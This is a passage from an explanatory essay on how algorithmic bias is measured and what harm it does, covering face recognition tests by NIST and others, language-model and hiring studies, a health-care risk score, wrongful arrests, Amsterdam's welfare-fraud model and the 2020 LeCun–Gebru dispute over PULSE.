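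Dropping low-confidence answers to lower the error rate may hide a different problem. Suppose a product misclassifies 17 of 100 darker-skinned women, and its maker drops the 40 least confident answers, 15 of which are wrong. The error rate falls to 2 in 60, or about 3%, but 40 women now get no answer. If the maker drops hardly any answers for lighter-skinned men, it has reduced the gap in errors by creating a gap in service. This could easily happen, since IBM's confidence scores in 2017 were close to 1 for lighter-skinned people but fell to about 0.75 for darker-skinned women. A fair report would give each group's error rate and the share of its answers that the threshold removed.

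Amazon advised police to use a 99% confidence threshold for facial recognition. But the Washington County Sheriff's Office, a customer, told Gizmodo, "We do not set nor do we utilize a confidence threshold." The office later said that it used Rekognition only for leads and that officers made the decisions.

Wood was right that the researchers had tested an old version, since Amazon released a major update in November 2018. The update made the result out of date but did not refute it, because Amazon was selling the old version when the researchers tested it. Buolamwini replied that customers may keep using old versions and asked how many had moved to the new one.

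Amazon ran its own test of the updated product on over 12,000 photos, with 1,000 men and 1,000 women from each of six ethnic groups, and found no significant difference in gender-classification accuracy across ethnicities. Buolamwini objected that Amazon had not given enough detail about the photos for anyone to assess the result. The 26 researchers objected that Amazon had used ethnicity in place of skin type. Skin type can vary widely within an ethnic group, so a product could fail on the darkest-skinned women in several groups without showing a significant difference between the groups.

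Wood reported a separate test of facial recognition, in which Amazon compared photos from parliamentary websites with a million other faces and found no false matches at the 99% threshold. This test covered the right feature, but a strict enough threshold can eliminate false matches in any system while also making it fail to recognise more people. Wood did not say how many matches were missed.

### The US standards institute's tests

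The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) soon ran the test that the dispute had lacked. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) tested 189 recognition algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photos of 8.49 million people. The photos came from US visa and immigration applications, border crossings and police mugshots.

They agreed with part of Amazon's case, noting that many people had cited two studies of gender classification as evidence against face recognition, although neither study had evaluated it. Smith (2025) still makes this mistake in *AI Bias is Not Ideological. It's Science*, which describes Gender Shades as a test of facial recognition algorithms.

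Grother and colleagues nevertheless found demographic differences in most of the recognition algorithms. The differences were largest for false positives, in which the software matches photos of two different people. False positive rates often varied between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. With the good-quality application photos, they were highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and lowest for people from Eastern Europe. In US mugshots, American Indians had the highest rates. Women had higher rates than men, though this difference was smaller than the one by race. Children and elderly people had higher rates than middle-aged adults.

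False negatives, in which the software fails to recognise that two photos show the same person, usually varied by a factor of less than 3. In mugshots, which police take with standardised equipment, white and African American people had the lowest false negative rates. In lower-quality border photos, people born in Africa and the Caribbean generally had higher rates. Photo quality therefore matters a good deal for false negatives, as sceptics of Gender Shades might have expected, but the large differences in false positives appeared in good photos.

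Not every algorithm showed these gaps. Some algorithms developed in China had low false positive rates for East Asian faces. In searches for one face among many, some of the most accurate algorithms showed no detectable difference in false positives between demographic groups. NIST quoted Patrick Grother, the lead author, as saying that the results from Asian developers were an encouraging sign that more diverse training data might help, although the study did not investigate causes.

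NIST has continued the tests. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* describes a summary table, updated in March 2025, for which NIST sets each algorithm's threshold so that the algorithm wrongly matches 3 in 100,000 pairs of different people overall. Both people in a pair have the same sex, age group and region of birth. NIST then compares the error rates of 50 groups (five regions, five age bands and two sexes) and divides the worst rate by the best.

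A ratio shows how unequal the errors are but not how common they are. If an algorithm wrongly matches 1 pair in a million in its best group and 100 in a million in its worst, the ratio is 100, though even the worst rate is only 1 in 10,000. NIST therefore publishes the best and worst rates next to the ratio.

The differences have not gone away as the technology has improved. *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, September 2026) reported that the top performers in one-to-one matching had changed but the gaps between demographic groups persisted.

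### Varieties of English and pictures of jobs

Language models produce open-ended text, so testing them requires people to judge the replies. Smith, who leads a responsible AI initiative at UC Berkeley, worked on a study that gave ChatGPT text in ten varieties of English, including Standard American, Standard British, African American and Indian English. Replies to the other eight varieties scored worse than replies to the two standard ones, by 9% on comprehension, 15% on condescension, 19% on stereotyping and 25% on demeaning content. ChatGPT also tended to answer in a standard variety even when the user wrote in another.

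These percentages summarise judgements, so they are more subjective than error rates. Two readers can agree that a photo shows a woman and still disagree about whether a reply is condescending. Native speakers of each variety rated the replies, which is sensible because such replies are addressed to them. But this means that different people judged different varieties, and if speakers of one variety are stricter raters, part of the gap comes from the raters. Comprehension ratings are less affected, because a reader can check whether the model understood the question. The study used GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, which newer models have long since replaced, so its figures cannot be taken to describe current products.

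Smith also describes a study of image generators she did with Leander Girrbach, Stephan Alaniz and Zeynep Akata. They asked for pictures of people in various occupations and everyday activities, and compared the occupational pictures with real employment data. Women appeared in 16% of the pictures of financial analysts, although they hold 43.9% of those jobs in the United States. In occupations where most workers are men, the generators almost always exaggerated the male majority.

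An image generator can exaggerate a majority even if its training data contains no hostile material. If 56% of the analysts in the training photos are men and the generator always draws the most typical case, every picture will show a man. If it only partly favors the typical case, men will appear in between 56% and 100% of the pictures.

The result also depends on the standard of comparison, as Danks and London's account of bias would predict. The generators underrepresent female analysts by about 28 percentage points compared with the US workforce, and by 34 points compared with an even split. The US figure may be the wrong standard for users in another country. Female analysts are underrepresented by every plausible standard, but the standards can disagree for jobs such as aerospace engineering, where few workers are women.

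### Simulated hiring

Researchers test for hiring bias by giving a model the same résumé under different names. *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) used more than 500 résumés and 500 job descriptions in nine occupations. The models it tested convert each text into a list of numbers and rank résumés by how close their numbers are to those of the job description. They significantly favored names associated with white people in 85.1% of the comparisons and women's names in only 11.1%.

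Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found preferences in the other direction. Where chat models treated groups differently, they favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. The models, which included ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, were asked whether to interview a candidate. Short instructions not to discriminate had worked in earlier, simpler tests, but interview rates differed by up to 12% once the prompt included realistic details, such as a company's name, a description of its culture and an order to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

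The software performed different tasks in the two studies. Ranking by similarity includes no step for judging whether a decision is fair, so associations between names and occupations in the training text can directly affect the order. Chat models are further trained on how to respond to people, which may teach them to avoid discrimination against particular groups, or to overcorrect for it. This would explain the change of direction, but comparing the two studies cannot prove it, because the models, résumés and tasks all differ.

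Prompts can also change the size of a gap without changing the model's preference. Suppose a model's scores follow a bell curve in each group, and one group scores a fifth of a standard deviation higher on average. If the prompt sets a cutoff that 98% of the lower-scoring group pass, about 99% of the other group pass, and a tester will hardly notice the difference. If the employer's prompt raises the cutoff until only 10% of the lower-scoring group pass, about 14% of the other group pass, and the difference is easier to detect.

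Across these studies, language models do not consistently favour white applicants or Black applicants. Preferring a Black woman to a white man with the same résumé is also a difference in treatment that needs justifying, so it belongs in bias research as much as the reverse does. Researchers have published results in both directions, which counts against the idea that such tests can produce only one answer.

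### Faults in the measurements

Some famous results have held up badly. In their introduction, Buolamwini and Gebru cite a 2016 study by Bolukbasi and colleagues of word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers. The researchers used these numbers to complete analogies, and for "man is to computer programmer as woman is to X" they got "homemaker".

To solve such an analogy, a program usually takes the numbers for "computer programmer", subtracts those for "man", adds those for "woman" and looks for the word nearest the result. The standard search excludes the words in the question, so the program has to return a different word even if "computer programmer" is by far the nearest.

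Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2020) identified this fault in *Fair Is Better than Sensational*. When they let the program answer with words from the question, it completed "man is to doctor as woman is to X" with "doctor". The three computational linguists wrote that word embeddings do contain human biases, but that analogies are a poor way to detect them and may have exaggerated some biases and hidden others.

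Benchmarks for stereotyping have had similar problems. Many consist of paired sentences that differ in the group they mention, and a model counts as biased if it assigns a higher probability to the stereotyped sentence. In *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (2021), Blodgett and four colleagues examined four such benchmarks and found that it was often unclear what they measured and that they relied on unstated assumptions. For example, if a benchmark compares "The Italian cooked dinner" with "The Finn cooked dinner", a model might assign a higher probability to the first sentence because it has absorbed a stereotype about Italians and food, or just because "Italian" is a more common word than "Finn". A score that mixes these two effects is hard to interpret, even if the benchmark has many pairs.

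Grother and colleagues pointed out that most academic studies of face recognition compared false negatives after fixing the false positive rate, which amounts to giving each group its own threshold. Almost all real systems use one threshold for everybody. The academic method therefore hid differences in false positives, which turned out to be the larger problem, and misstated the false negatives, making the technology look more equal than it was.

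Computational linguists, bias researchers and government testers found these faults. Their corrections support the charge of poor measurement against particular results, especially the analogies, which people kept repeating. The corrections do not affect the counts in Gender Shades or NIST's error rates, which do not use analogies or paired sentences.

### From a difference in outputs to a harm

Even a sound test of a system's outputs doesn't establish who is harmed, because the same error has different consequences in different settings. Grother and colleagues give several examples. If a phone fails to recognise its owner, the owner can usually try again, but if it accepts a stranger, the owner's security suffers. In a search for passport fraud, a false positive can lead to a false accusation, detention or deportation, while a false negative helps the person committing the fraud. Fraudsters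 from a group with a high false negative rate would therefore be harder to catch.

Small differences in error rates grow when a system searches a large database. Suppose a system wrongly matches 1 pair of photos in 100,000 for one group and 1 in 10,000 for another, and police compare a suspect's photo with photos of 10,000 other people from the suspect's group. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − (1 − f)^10,000, where f is the error rate for a single pair. That is about 10% for the first group and 63% for the second. NIST cautions that some search algorithms do not work this way, so testers have to measure them separately.

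These rates don't matter in some investigations, because police can set the threshold to zero and ask for the 50 most similar faces. The software then returns 50 candidates whoever the suspect is, and the result depends on the officer who looks through them. Grother and colleagues cite evidence that people are often poor at comparing unfamiliar faces and that their accuracy varies with sex and race.

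The language and hiring tests also don't measure how a model's output affects people. A condescending reply might make someone abandon a claim for benefits, or the person might ignore the tone and get the money. An employer might interview everyone a model recommends, or read all the résumés anyway. To measure these effects, researchers need records from the agencies and companies that use the systems, including what staff did with each output and what happened to the person afterwards.

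## Evidence from systems in use

Outsiders rarely get the records that would show whether a biased output harmed anyone, because most large systems are proprietary and personal data are private. The best-known exception is a study of American health care.

### A health-care score that predicted cost

Many US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra attention from nurses and more primary care appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use software to choose patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used commercial product. Industry estimates suggest that tools of this type score about 200 million people in the United States each year. The data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients, all insured, at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The researchers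 had the scores, the software's inputs, the quantity it predicted and the patients' medical records.

The software and the hospital worked in three steps:

1. The software read a year of each patient's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs, but not race.
2. It predicted what the patient's care would cost the following year, and the hospital treated that prediction as a measure of medical need.
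3. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme. For those above the 55th, it prompted their doctors to consider enrolling them.

The second step caused the problem. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients' care cost $1,801 a year less on average than white patients' care. Suppose two patients are equally ill, but care costs $10,000 a year for the white patient and $8,200 for the Black patient. A program that predicts both costs perfectly will give the Black patient a lower score. To get the same score, the Black patient would have to be ill enough to need another $1,800 of care.

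Obermeyer and colleagues found this pattern across the range of scores. At the 97th percentile, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients averaged 3.8, a gap of 26.3%. Test results are a useful check on these counts because diagnoses depend partly on how often people see a doctor. They showed that Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

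However, the score was calibrated by race, the standard of fairness that COMPAS's defenders relied on, but only as a prediction of cost. Black patients with the median score cost $5,147 the next year, and white patients cost $4,995.

To test whether the target was responsible, the researchers trained three new models on the hospital's data. None used race, and they differed only in what they predicted. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3%.

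| What the model predicted | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those the algorithm selected. The selected patients also accounted for more of the illness and less of the spending, so whether accuracy went up or down depends on what the hospital wanted to predict.

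The paper's abstract gives a higher figure, estimating that correcting the disparity would raise the share of Black patients getting extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. This comes from a simulation in which the researchers replaced healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The simulation relied on knowing how ill everyone had turned out to be. A hospital has to predict illness, so the 26.7% is a better guide to what it could achieve.

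Doctors had a say in who enrolled, so they could have corrected for flaws in the scores, but they changed little. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking patients at random from each score band, at the rate the hospital enrolled them, would have given 18.3%, and the difference was not statistically significant in the researchers' test. Picking those with the worst predicted health in each band would have given 26.9%.

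The researchers contacted the manufacturer only after finishing their analysis. The manufacturer, which had every reason to look for a mistake, repeated the work on 3,695,943 of its own records and found the same bias. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. A new target that combined health and cost cut this excess to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. Hospitals may not need millions of records for such a check. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a method for choosing the less biased target, which its developers tried on 1,024 patients.

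Even a hospital that cared only about savings would have had a reason to reconsider using total cost as the target. A defender of the original software could argue that the groups really do differ in cost and that the programme exists partly to save money, and Obermeyer and colleagues accept that predicting cost was a reasonable choice. But these programmes mainly prevent emergencies rather than reduce all costs, and the model that predicted avoidable costs also selected many more Black patients than the model that predicted total cost.

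The experiment is strong evidence that the choice of target produced much of the gap. It doesn't show why Black patients cost less, but other research points to poverty, distrust of the health system and the way doctors treat Black patients. In one trial, Black patients took up more preventive care when researchers randomly assigned them a Black doctor. The study documents unequal access to help, but not how many people became sicker because they missed a place. Any damage to health is an inference that relies on outside evidence that the programmes work. The study's own checks ruled out a large effect on patients' health measures within the year.

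Other researchers have designed algorithms to reduce a disparity from the start. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* discusses one that Pierson and colleagues developed to assess pain.

### Wrongful arrests after face matches

In July 2025, US Marshals in Tennessee arrested Angela Lipps at gunpoint after a facial recognition mistake. TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* reports that she is suing the city of Fargo and a detective for $10 million. The ACLU (2026), a civil liberties organisation, wrote to police in Montgomery County, Maryland, on behalf of Kimberlee Williams. The county jailed her for months after a false match, although she lived in Oklahoma and had never been to Maryland. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reports more than a dozen wrongful arrests linked to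 the technology in recent years.

Police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 on suspicion of check fraud, and prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank. In November 2026, a federal judge refused to dismiss his lawsuit against the detective, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). The judge held that the Constitution forbids an arrest based only on an AI match, and that the detective did not have immunity at this stage. Osorio still has to prove that the detective relied on the match alone.

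Much of the blame in these cases may belong to police officers. According to Osorio's complaint, his local department's policy allowed officers to use matches only as leads. In Reno, Nevada, an officer took full responsibility for arresting a man named Killinger. The officer testified in January 2026 that such an arrest needed corroboration and that there was none, according to the complaint quoted in Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*. Payne (2026), in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*, attributes a string of wrongful arrests to faulty use of the software and a lack of investigative rigour.

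In another Florida case, police linked a man named Dillon to an incident at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) alleges that an officer left several facts out of the warrant application: the photo was low quality, licence plate records indicated that Dillon's vehicles were not in the county around that time, and he had distinctive features that the suspect lacked. The officer also allegedly omitted that Dillon, supposedly a regular customer of the restaurant, lived in Fort Myers, on the other side of the state. If these allegations are true, a careful officer could have prevented the arrest.

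The software still mattered, because without it Maryland police would have been unlikely to suspect a woman in Oklahoma who had never visited their state. Face searches also look for the most similar faces in a database, so an innocent person who comes up will often resemble the suspect. An officer who checks the match by comparing the two photos is therefore partly repeating the software's test.

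The cases show that false matches can put innocent people in jail, but not that the unequal error rates NIST measured caused any particular arrest, because every group has some false matches. Even a count of wrongful arrests by race would not be enough. If 8 of 12 wrongful arrests involved members of one group, and police also ran two-thirds of their searches on suspects from that group, the risk per search would be the same for that group as for everyone else. To separate the effects of biased software from those of unequal policing, researchers would need to know how many searches police ran, on whom, and how many led to a correct arrest. They would need similar figures for witness identifications to tell whether face matching is worse than the methods it replaces.

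### Welfare fraud in Rotterdam and Amsterdam

Dutch authorities have a poor record with fraud-detection software. *The Limits of Ethical AI*, by the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, describes how an algorithm played a leading role in a childcare benefits scandal. Tens of thousands of families were falsely accused of fraud, and the government resigned.

Rotterdam began using a risk-scoring algorithm on welfare recipients in 2018, according to van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes (2025). Lighthouse Reports' *A detailed explainer on what we did and how we did it* describes how journalists obtained the algorithm's training data, model file and code. They found that it used recipients' clothing and fluency in Dutch, and that it targeted single mothers with migrant backgrounds. Running a model in this way shows whom it ranks as risky, but only the results of investigations can show whether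 those people had done anything wrong.

Amsterdam tried to build a fairer model, Smart Check, to flag welfare applications for investigation. The city hoped to carry out fewer investigations than before and find a problem in a higher share of them. It chose a type of model whose workings staff could inspect, and gave it 15 inputs that did not include gender or ethnic background. It also hired consultants, spoke to academics and sought the views of a council of welfare recipients, who sharply criticised the project. Wrong flags could harm applicants, because investigators could demand bank statements, summon people to meetings and visit their homes.

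Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the following results for the first version.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share wrongly flagged among those who did not merit investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
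| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The city decided to equalise the second measure, to spread the burden of wrongful investigation evenly. The model was biased against non-Dutch applicants on that measure but against Dutch applicants on the last one. The two groups' base rates help to explain the conflict. About 47% of Dutch applicants and 60% of non-Dutch applicants merited investigation, calculated by dividing the second row by the third to get the share who did not.

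That may be a real group difference, but the city admitted that its labels for past cases were open to subjective interpretation. If caseworkers had been quicker to suspect foreigners, the records would show a higher rate among foreigners even if both groups made mistakes equally often.

The city then adjusted the weight of past cases in training. Among applications that merited investigation, it gave more weight to those from people with Western nationalities and less to the others. Among applications that didn't, it did the reverse. Non-Western applicants had been almost twice as likely as Western ones to be wrongly flagged, and on the test data this gap almost disappeared. But the adjustment also increased the difference in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants.

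In a pilot with live applications in 2023, the bias reappeared in the opposite direction. The model was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also led to more investigations, but the chance that an investigation would find something barely changed. The city announced in late November 2023 that it would shelve the pilot.

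The Dutch government's Algorithm Register lists the tool as out of use. The entry, *Researchworthiness*, still includes the city's earlier assessment that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics and was better than staff at choosing applications to investigate, but the pilot supported neither claim.

Part of the failure probably came from setting the model's cutoff too low. More than half of the training cases merited investigation, but caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in the real population. A higher cutoff would have reduced the number of flags. Lighthouse Reports found the reversal between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants harder to explain. Its analysis depended on the city, which ran the journalists' tests on confidential data and could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results.

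Caseworkers also showed bias under the old process. Women were more likely than men to face a wrongful investigation, and non-Dutch applicants seemed less likely to face one than applicants with only Dutch nationality. The first version of Smart Check was more biased against vulnerable groups than the caseworkers, and the adjusted version looked fairer than the caseworkers until the pilot. During the pilot the model replaced the caseworkers' screening entirely, so nobody can say whether they would have treated the same applicants better.

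### Hiring software in court

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in 2023. He alleges that its screening tools discriminated against him because of his race, age and disability, according to WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026). *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit* (Hale, 2026) reports his claim that the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers considered him.

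In June 2026, a federal judge refused to dismiss claims against Workday, as Sellers (2026) reports in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*. These included claims of disability discrimination and violations of California employment law, according to Sunil (2026) in *Workday to face lawsuit over hiring bias in AI-driven HR software*. Workday had argued that California's civil rights laws did not apply. Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says* reports that the judge called this position "odd" because it seemed to expose the company to the laws of all 50 states and of other countries.

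When judges decide whether to dismiss a case, they generally assume that the plaintiff's factual claims are true and ask whether the alleged conduct would break the law. The ruling is therefore not a finding that Workday's software discriminates.

How strongly 100 rejections suggest bias depends on how hard the jobs were to get. If a typical applicant has a 5% chance of an interview each time and the decisions are independent, the chance of 100 rejections in a row is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. If the chance of an interview is 1%, it is 0.99^100, or about 37%. But the decisions may not be independent. If many employers use the same software, one unjustified low score could follow an applicant from job to job, whereas 100 separate recruiters would be less likely to make the same mistake. An applicant who lacks a qualification that many of the jobs require would also be rejected repeatedly.

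Workday could also point to its customers, who may choose the screening criteria and make the final decisions. To decide between these explanations, a court would need many applicants' scores and qualifications, each employer's settings, and a record of what recruiters did with the scores. Simulated hiring tests can't supply this evidence, because they use invented applications and usually different software.

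### From a pattern to a cause

Real records can reveal problems that a controlled test misses. Amsterdam's model passed its test on past applications but failed on new ones. The hospital software would have passed a test in which researchers changed only a patient's race, because race was not an input. The bias became visible only when Obermeyer and colleagues compared the scores with how sick the patients were.

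The people who use a system may not notice such problems. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives the example of a sepsis warning system that hundreds of US hospitals used before anyone tested it independently. Researchers who checked it against 38,455 hospital stays found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors had not recognised how bad it was, since they saw the alerts one patient at a time.

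But records rarely show why a difference arose. Résumés in a controlled test can differ only in the name, whereas real applicants differ in many ways at once. Kusner and Loftus (2020) point out in *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms* that several causal explanations can fit the same data equally well, so researchers also need experiments, expert knowledge and explicit assumptions. They add that experiments can underestimate discrimination, because few parts of a person's life are as easy to change as the name on a form.

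Discrimination is also hard to measure in the fraud cases. Hilde Weerts, quoted in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, observes that people can only really determine discrimination after it has happened. Even then, an agency learns little about applicants it never investigated, so it may not know how many mistakes its software missed in each group. Investigating a small random sample of applications, whatever their scores, would give a fairer estimate of how often each group makes mistakes, but it would also subject more innocent people to the investigations that Amsterdam was trying to avoid.

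## The 2020 dispute between Yann LeCun and Timnit Gebru

In June 2020, Yann LeCun and Timnit Gebru argued on Twitter for a week about why an image tool had turned Barack Obama into a white man. LeCun, a Turing Award winner, was Facebook's chief AI scientist until 2025, according to Dartmouth's *Yann LeCun*. Gebru worked at Google, which forced her out that December, according to MIT Technology Review (2020). They disagreed about how much of a system's bias comes from its data. Domingos went further than LeCun, arguing that formulas cannot be biased at all.

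### The tool and the tweets

The tool, PULSE, takes a tiny, blocky picture of a face and produces a sharp one. Menon, Damian and colleagues (2020), in *PULSE*, describe how it works:

1. PULSE picks a random starting point in StyleGAN, an Nvidia program that generates realistic faces, and gets a face.
2. It shrinks that face and compares the result with the blocky picture.
3. It adjusts the starting point to bring the two closer, and repeats this for 100 rounds while staying in the region where StyleGAN's faces look realistic.

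At the largest magnification the researchers tried, each pixel of the input stands for 4,096 pixels of the output. A huge number of faces therefore fit the same input, and PULSE returns one of them without identifying the person in the original. StyleGAN had been trained on FFHQ, a collection of 70,000 face photos from Flickr.

A programmer posted an easy-to-use version of PULSE on 19 June, and the next day a Twitter user gave it a pixelated photo of Obama and shared the white face it produced. Brad Wyble, a professor at Penn State, wrote that the image showed the dangers of bias in AI. LeCun answered on 21 June, "ML systems are biased when data is biased." He wrote that PULSE made everyone look white because FFHQ contains mainly photos of white people. If someone trains the same system on photos from Senegal, he wrote, "everyone will look African".

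Gebru replied that she was sick of this framing. "You can't just reduce harms caused by ML to dataset bias," she wrote in a tweet that Andrey Kurenkov collected for The Gradient. Amid worldwide protests against racism, she told LeCun to listen for once to people from marginalised communities, and to watch a tutorial she had just given with a colleague at CVPR, a computer vision conference. LeCun also wrote that engineers needed to take more care than researchers, because bias had worse consequences in a product than in an academic paper. Exasperated, Gebru pointed out that experts had already explained the subject at ICLR, a conference of which LeCun was president.

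On 22 June LeCun posted a thread of 17 tweets. He denied saying that data were the only cause of bias, and listed five causes: the data, the features a system uses, the model's architecture, the objective it optimises, and the way people deploy it. He maintained that the bias in PULSE clearly came from the data. He ended by asking that "people like us" discuss such questions "in a non-emotional and rational manner" and avoid assuming bad intent. Gebru said she had better things to do. LeCun said he was sad that she wouldn't discuss the substance.

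On 25 June LeCun endorsed an anonymous Twitter user's complaint that social justice norms were making it harder to debate ideas. Later that day he told Gebru that he admired her work, adding, "I'm sorry that the way I communicated here became the story." She replied that it became the story because it was part of "a pattern of marginalization", according to Synced's *Yann LeCun Quits Twitter Amid Acrimonious Exchanges on AI Bias*. Jerome Pesenti, Facebook's vice president of AI, apologised too. On 28 June LeCun asked people to stop attacking Gebru and his other critics, and left Twitter for a time.

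### What turned Obama white

Taken literally, LeCun's first sentence means only that biased data are enough to bias a system. It doesn't rule out other causes, though a reader could easily think it did. His explanation of PULSE is more specific, and researchers have since tested it.

Menon and colleagues added a section on bias to their paper. To test whether PULSE's search was failing on people of colour, they ran it on a more diverse set of photos. It found a matching face for 79.2% of Black people, 83.4% of white people, and 87.0% to 90.2% of people in the other five groups. Since white people had the second-lowest rate, search failures could hardly explain why PULSE favoured white faces. Changing the region PULSE searched and restarting from new random points made no apparent difference. The researchers concluded that StyleGAN produced white faces far more often than others, which supports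 LeCun.

The artist Mario Klingemann used the same StyleGAN and the same blurred image of Obama but changed the search, and got more non-white faces, The Verge reported in *What a machine learning tool that turns Obama white can (and can’t)* (2020). He cautioned that nobody can judge an algorithm from a few samples.

In *Fairness for Image Generation with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes* (2021), Jalal, Karmalkar and colleagues ran a larger test with cats and dogs, which are easier to label than races. They trained a version of StyleGAN on photos that were 80% dogs. They shrank photos of 500 dogs and 125 cats to 8 by 8 pixels, then reconstructed them with PULSE and with posterior sampling, which picks at random among the possible originals, giving likelier ones a better chance.

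| Result | PULSE | Posterior sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Cats turned into dogs | 101 of 125 (81%) | 70 of 125 (56%) |
| Dogs turned into cats | 10 of 500 (2%) | 59 of 500 (12%) |
| Cats' share of the output (20% of the input) | 5% | 18% |

Both methods used the same training photos, so the difference comes from the algorithm. When the researchers trained on 80% cats instead, PULSE turned 123 of the 125 dogs into cats and got only one of 500 cats wrong. LeCun predicted much the same for photos from Senegal. But a system that merely reflected its data would not turn almost all of the minority into members of the majority.

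Jalal and colleagues explain how optimizing a program for accuracy can make it exaggerate a majority. Suppose 80% of the animals are dogs, and a blurry photo is twice as likely to arise from a cat as from a dog. The chance that it shows a dog is still (0.8 × 1)/(0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2), or two-thirds. A program that always picks the likelier animal will draw a dog. If no photo is more cat-like than this one, it will never draw a cat. Posterior sampling, which draws each animal in proportion to its probability given the photo, would draw a cat from this one a third of the time.

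Posterior sampling made 129 mistakes to PULSE's 111, and its error rate was still much higher for cats than for dogs. Jalal and colleagues prove that when one group is a majority and the pictures are ambiguous, no method can both give all groups the same error rate and keep their shares of the output equal to their shares of the input, so people have to choose which kind of fairness they want, as in the COMPAS dispute.

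Research on image generators supports a similar conclusion. For *Studying Bias in GANs through the Lens of Race*, Maluleke, Thakkar and colleagues (2022) had workers label 1,000 FFHQ photos, and the workers labelled 69% of the faces white and 4% Black. A generator trained on FFHQ roughly reproduced that mix, and generators trained on sets that were 20%, 50% or 80% Black roughly reproduced the mix in their own training sets. These results support LeCun's position, although co-author Devin Guillory had been among his sharpest critics on Twitter.

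The other main finding supports the critics. People often use truncation, a setting that pulls generated faces towards the average so that they look more realistic. Strong truncation cut the Black share of generated faces from 4% to zero. With a mostly Black training set, truncation made the output even more heavily Black. So the person who chooses the setting determines how much the output underrepresents whichever group is the minority in the training data.

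*The Fight for Ethics in AI's Lossy Compression Problem* (2021), an essay that defends LeCun, objected that nobody had shown PULSE to be biased independently of its training data, but conceded that most algorithms amplify what is common in a dataset and lose what is rare. The experiment that Jalal and colleagues published three months later shows that PULSE's search adds to the imbalance in the data, but not that PULSE would favour white faces whatever the data. The remaining disagreement is partly about whether to call this amplification a fault of the data or of the model.

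### Balancing the data

LeCun's proposed remedy was to show the network each category of example equally often during training. The theory partly supports him, because posterior sampling gives two groups equal error rates if they have equal weight.

But someone first has to decide what the groups are. Jalal and colleagues prove that, with blurred pictures, no method can guarantee equal error rates both when people are grouped as white and Asian and when they are grouped as white, South Asian and East Asian. According to *Bias in the Machine?*, Sara Hooker, who worked at Google at the time of the dispute, considers two conditions necessary for fixing bias through data. Developers must know in advance which attributes lead to harm, and they must have complete and reliable labels for them. They rarely have both. Alex Rubinsteyn, who took part in the Twitter discussion, added that balancing the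 categories is itself an algorithmic choice.

### A choice of loss function

El Mahdi El Mhamdi, another participant, tried to show that algorithms matter by pointing to the loss function, the formula that scores a program's mistakes during training. He wrote that if developers trained the system on the whole American population with squared error, almost everyone would look white, but that with absolute error, more people might look Black.

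To test the idea in a much simpler case, suppose a face is a single number, 0.8 for 70% of people and 0.2 for the other 30%. A program with no other information must give one guess, c, for everybody.

With squared error, the average loss for a guess c is 0.7(0.8 − c)² + 0.3(0.2 − c)². This is smallest at the mean, 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62. With absolute error, the average loss for c between 0.2 and 0.8 is 0.7(0.8 − c) + 0.3(c − 0.2), or 0.5 − 0.4c. This keeps falling until c reaches the median, 0.8.

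| Loss function | Best guess | Majority's error | Minority's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.62 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Absolute error | 0.80 | 0 | 0.60 |

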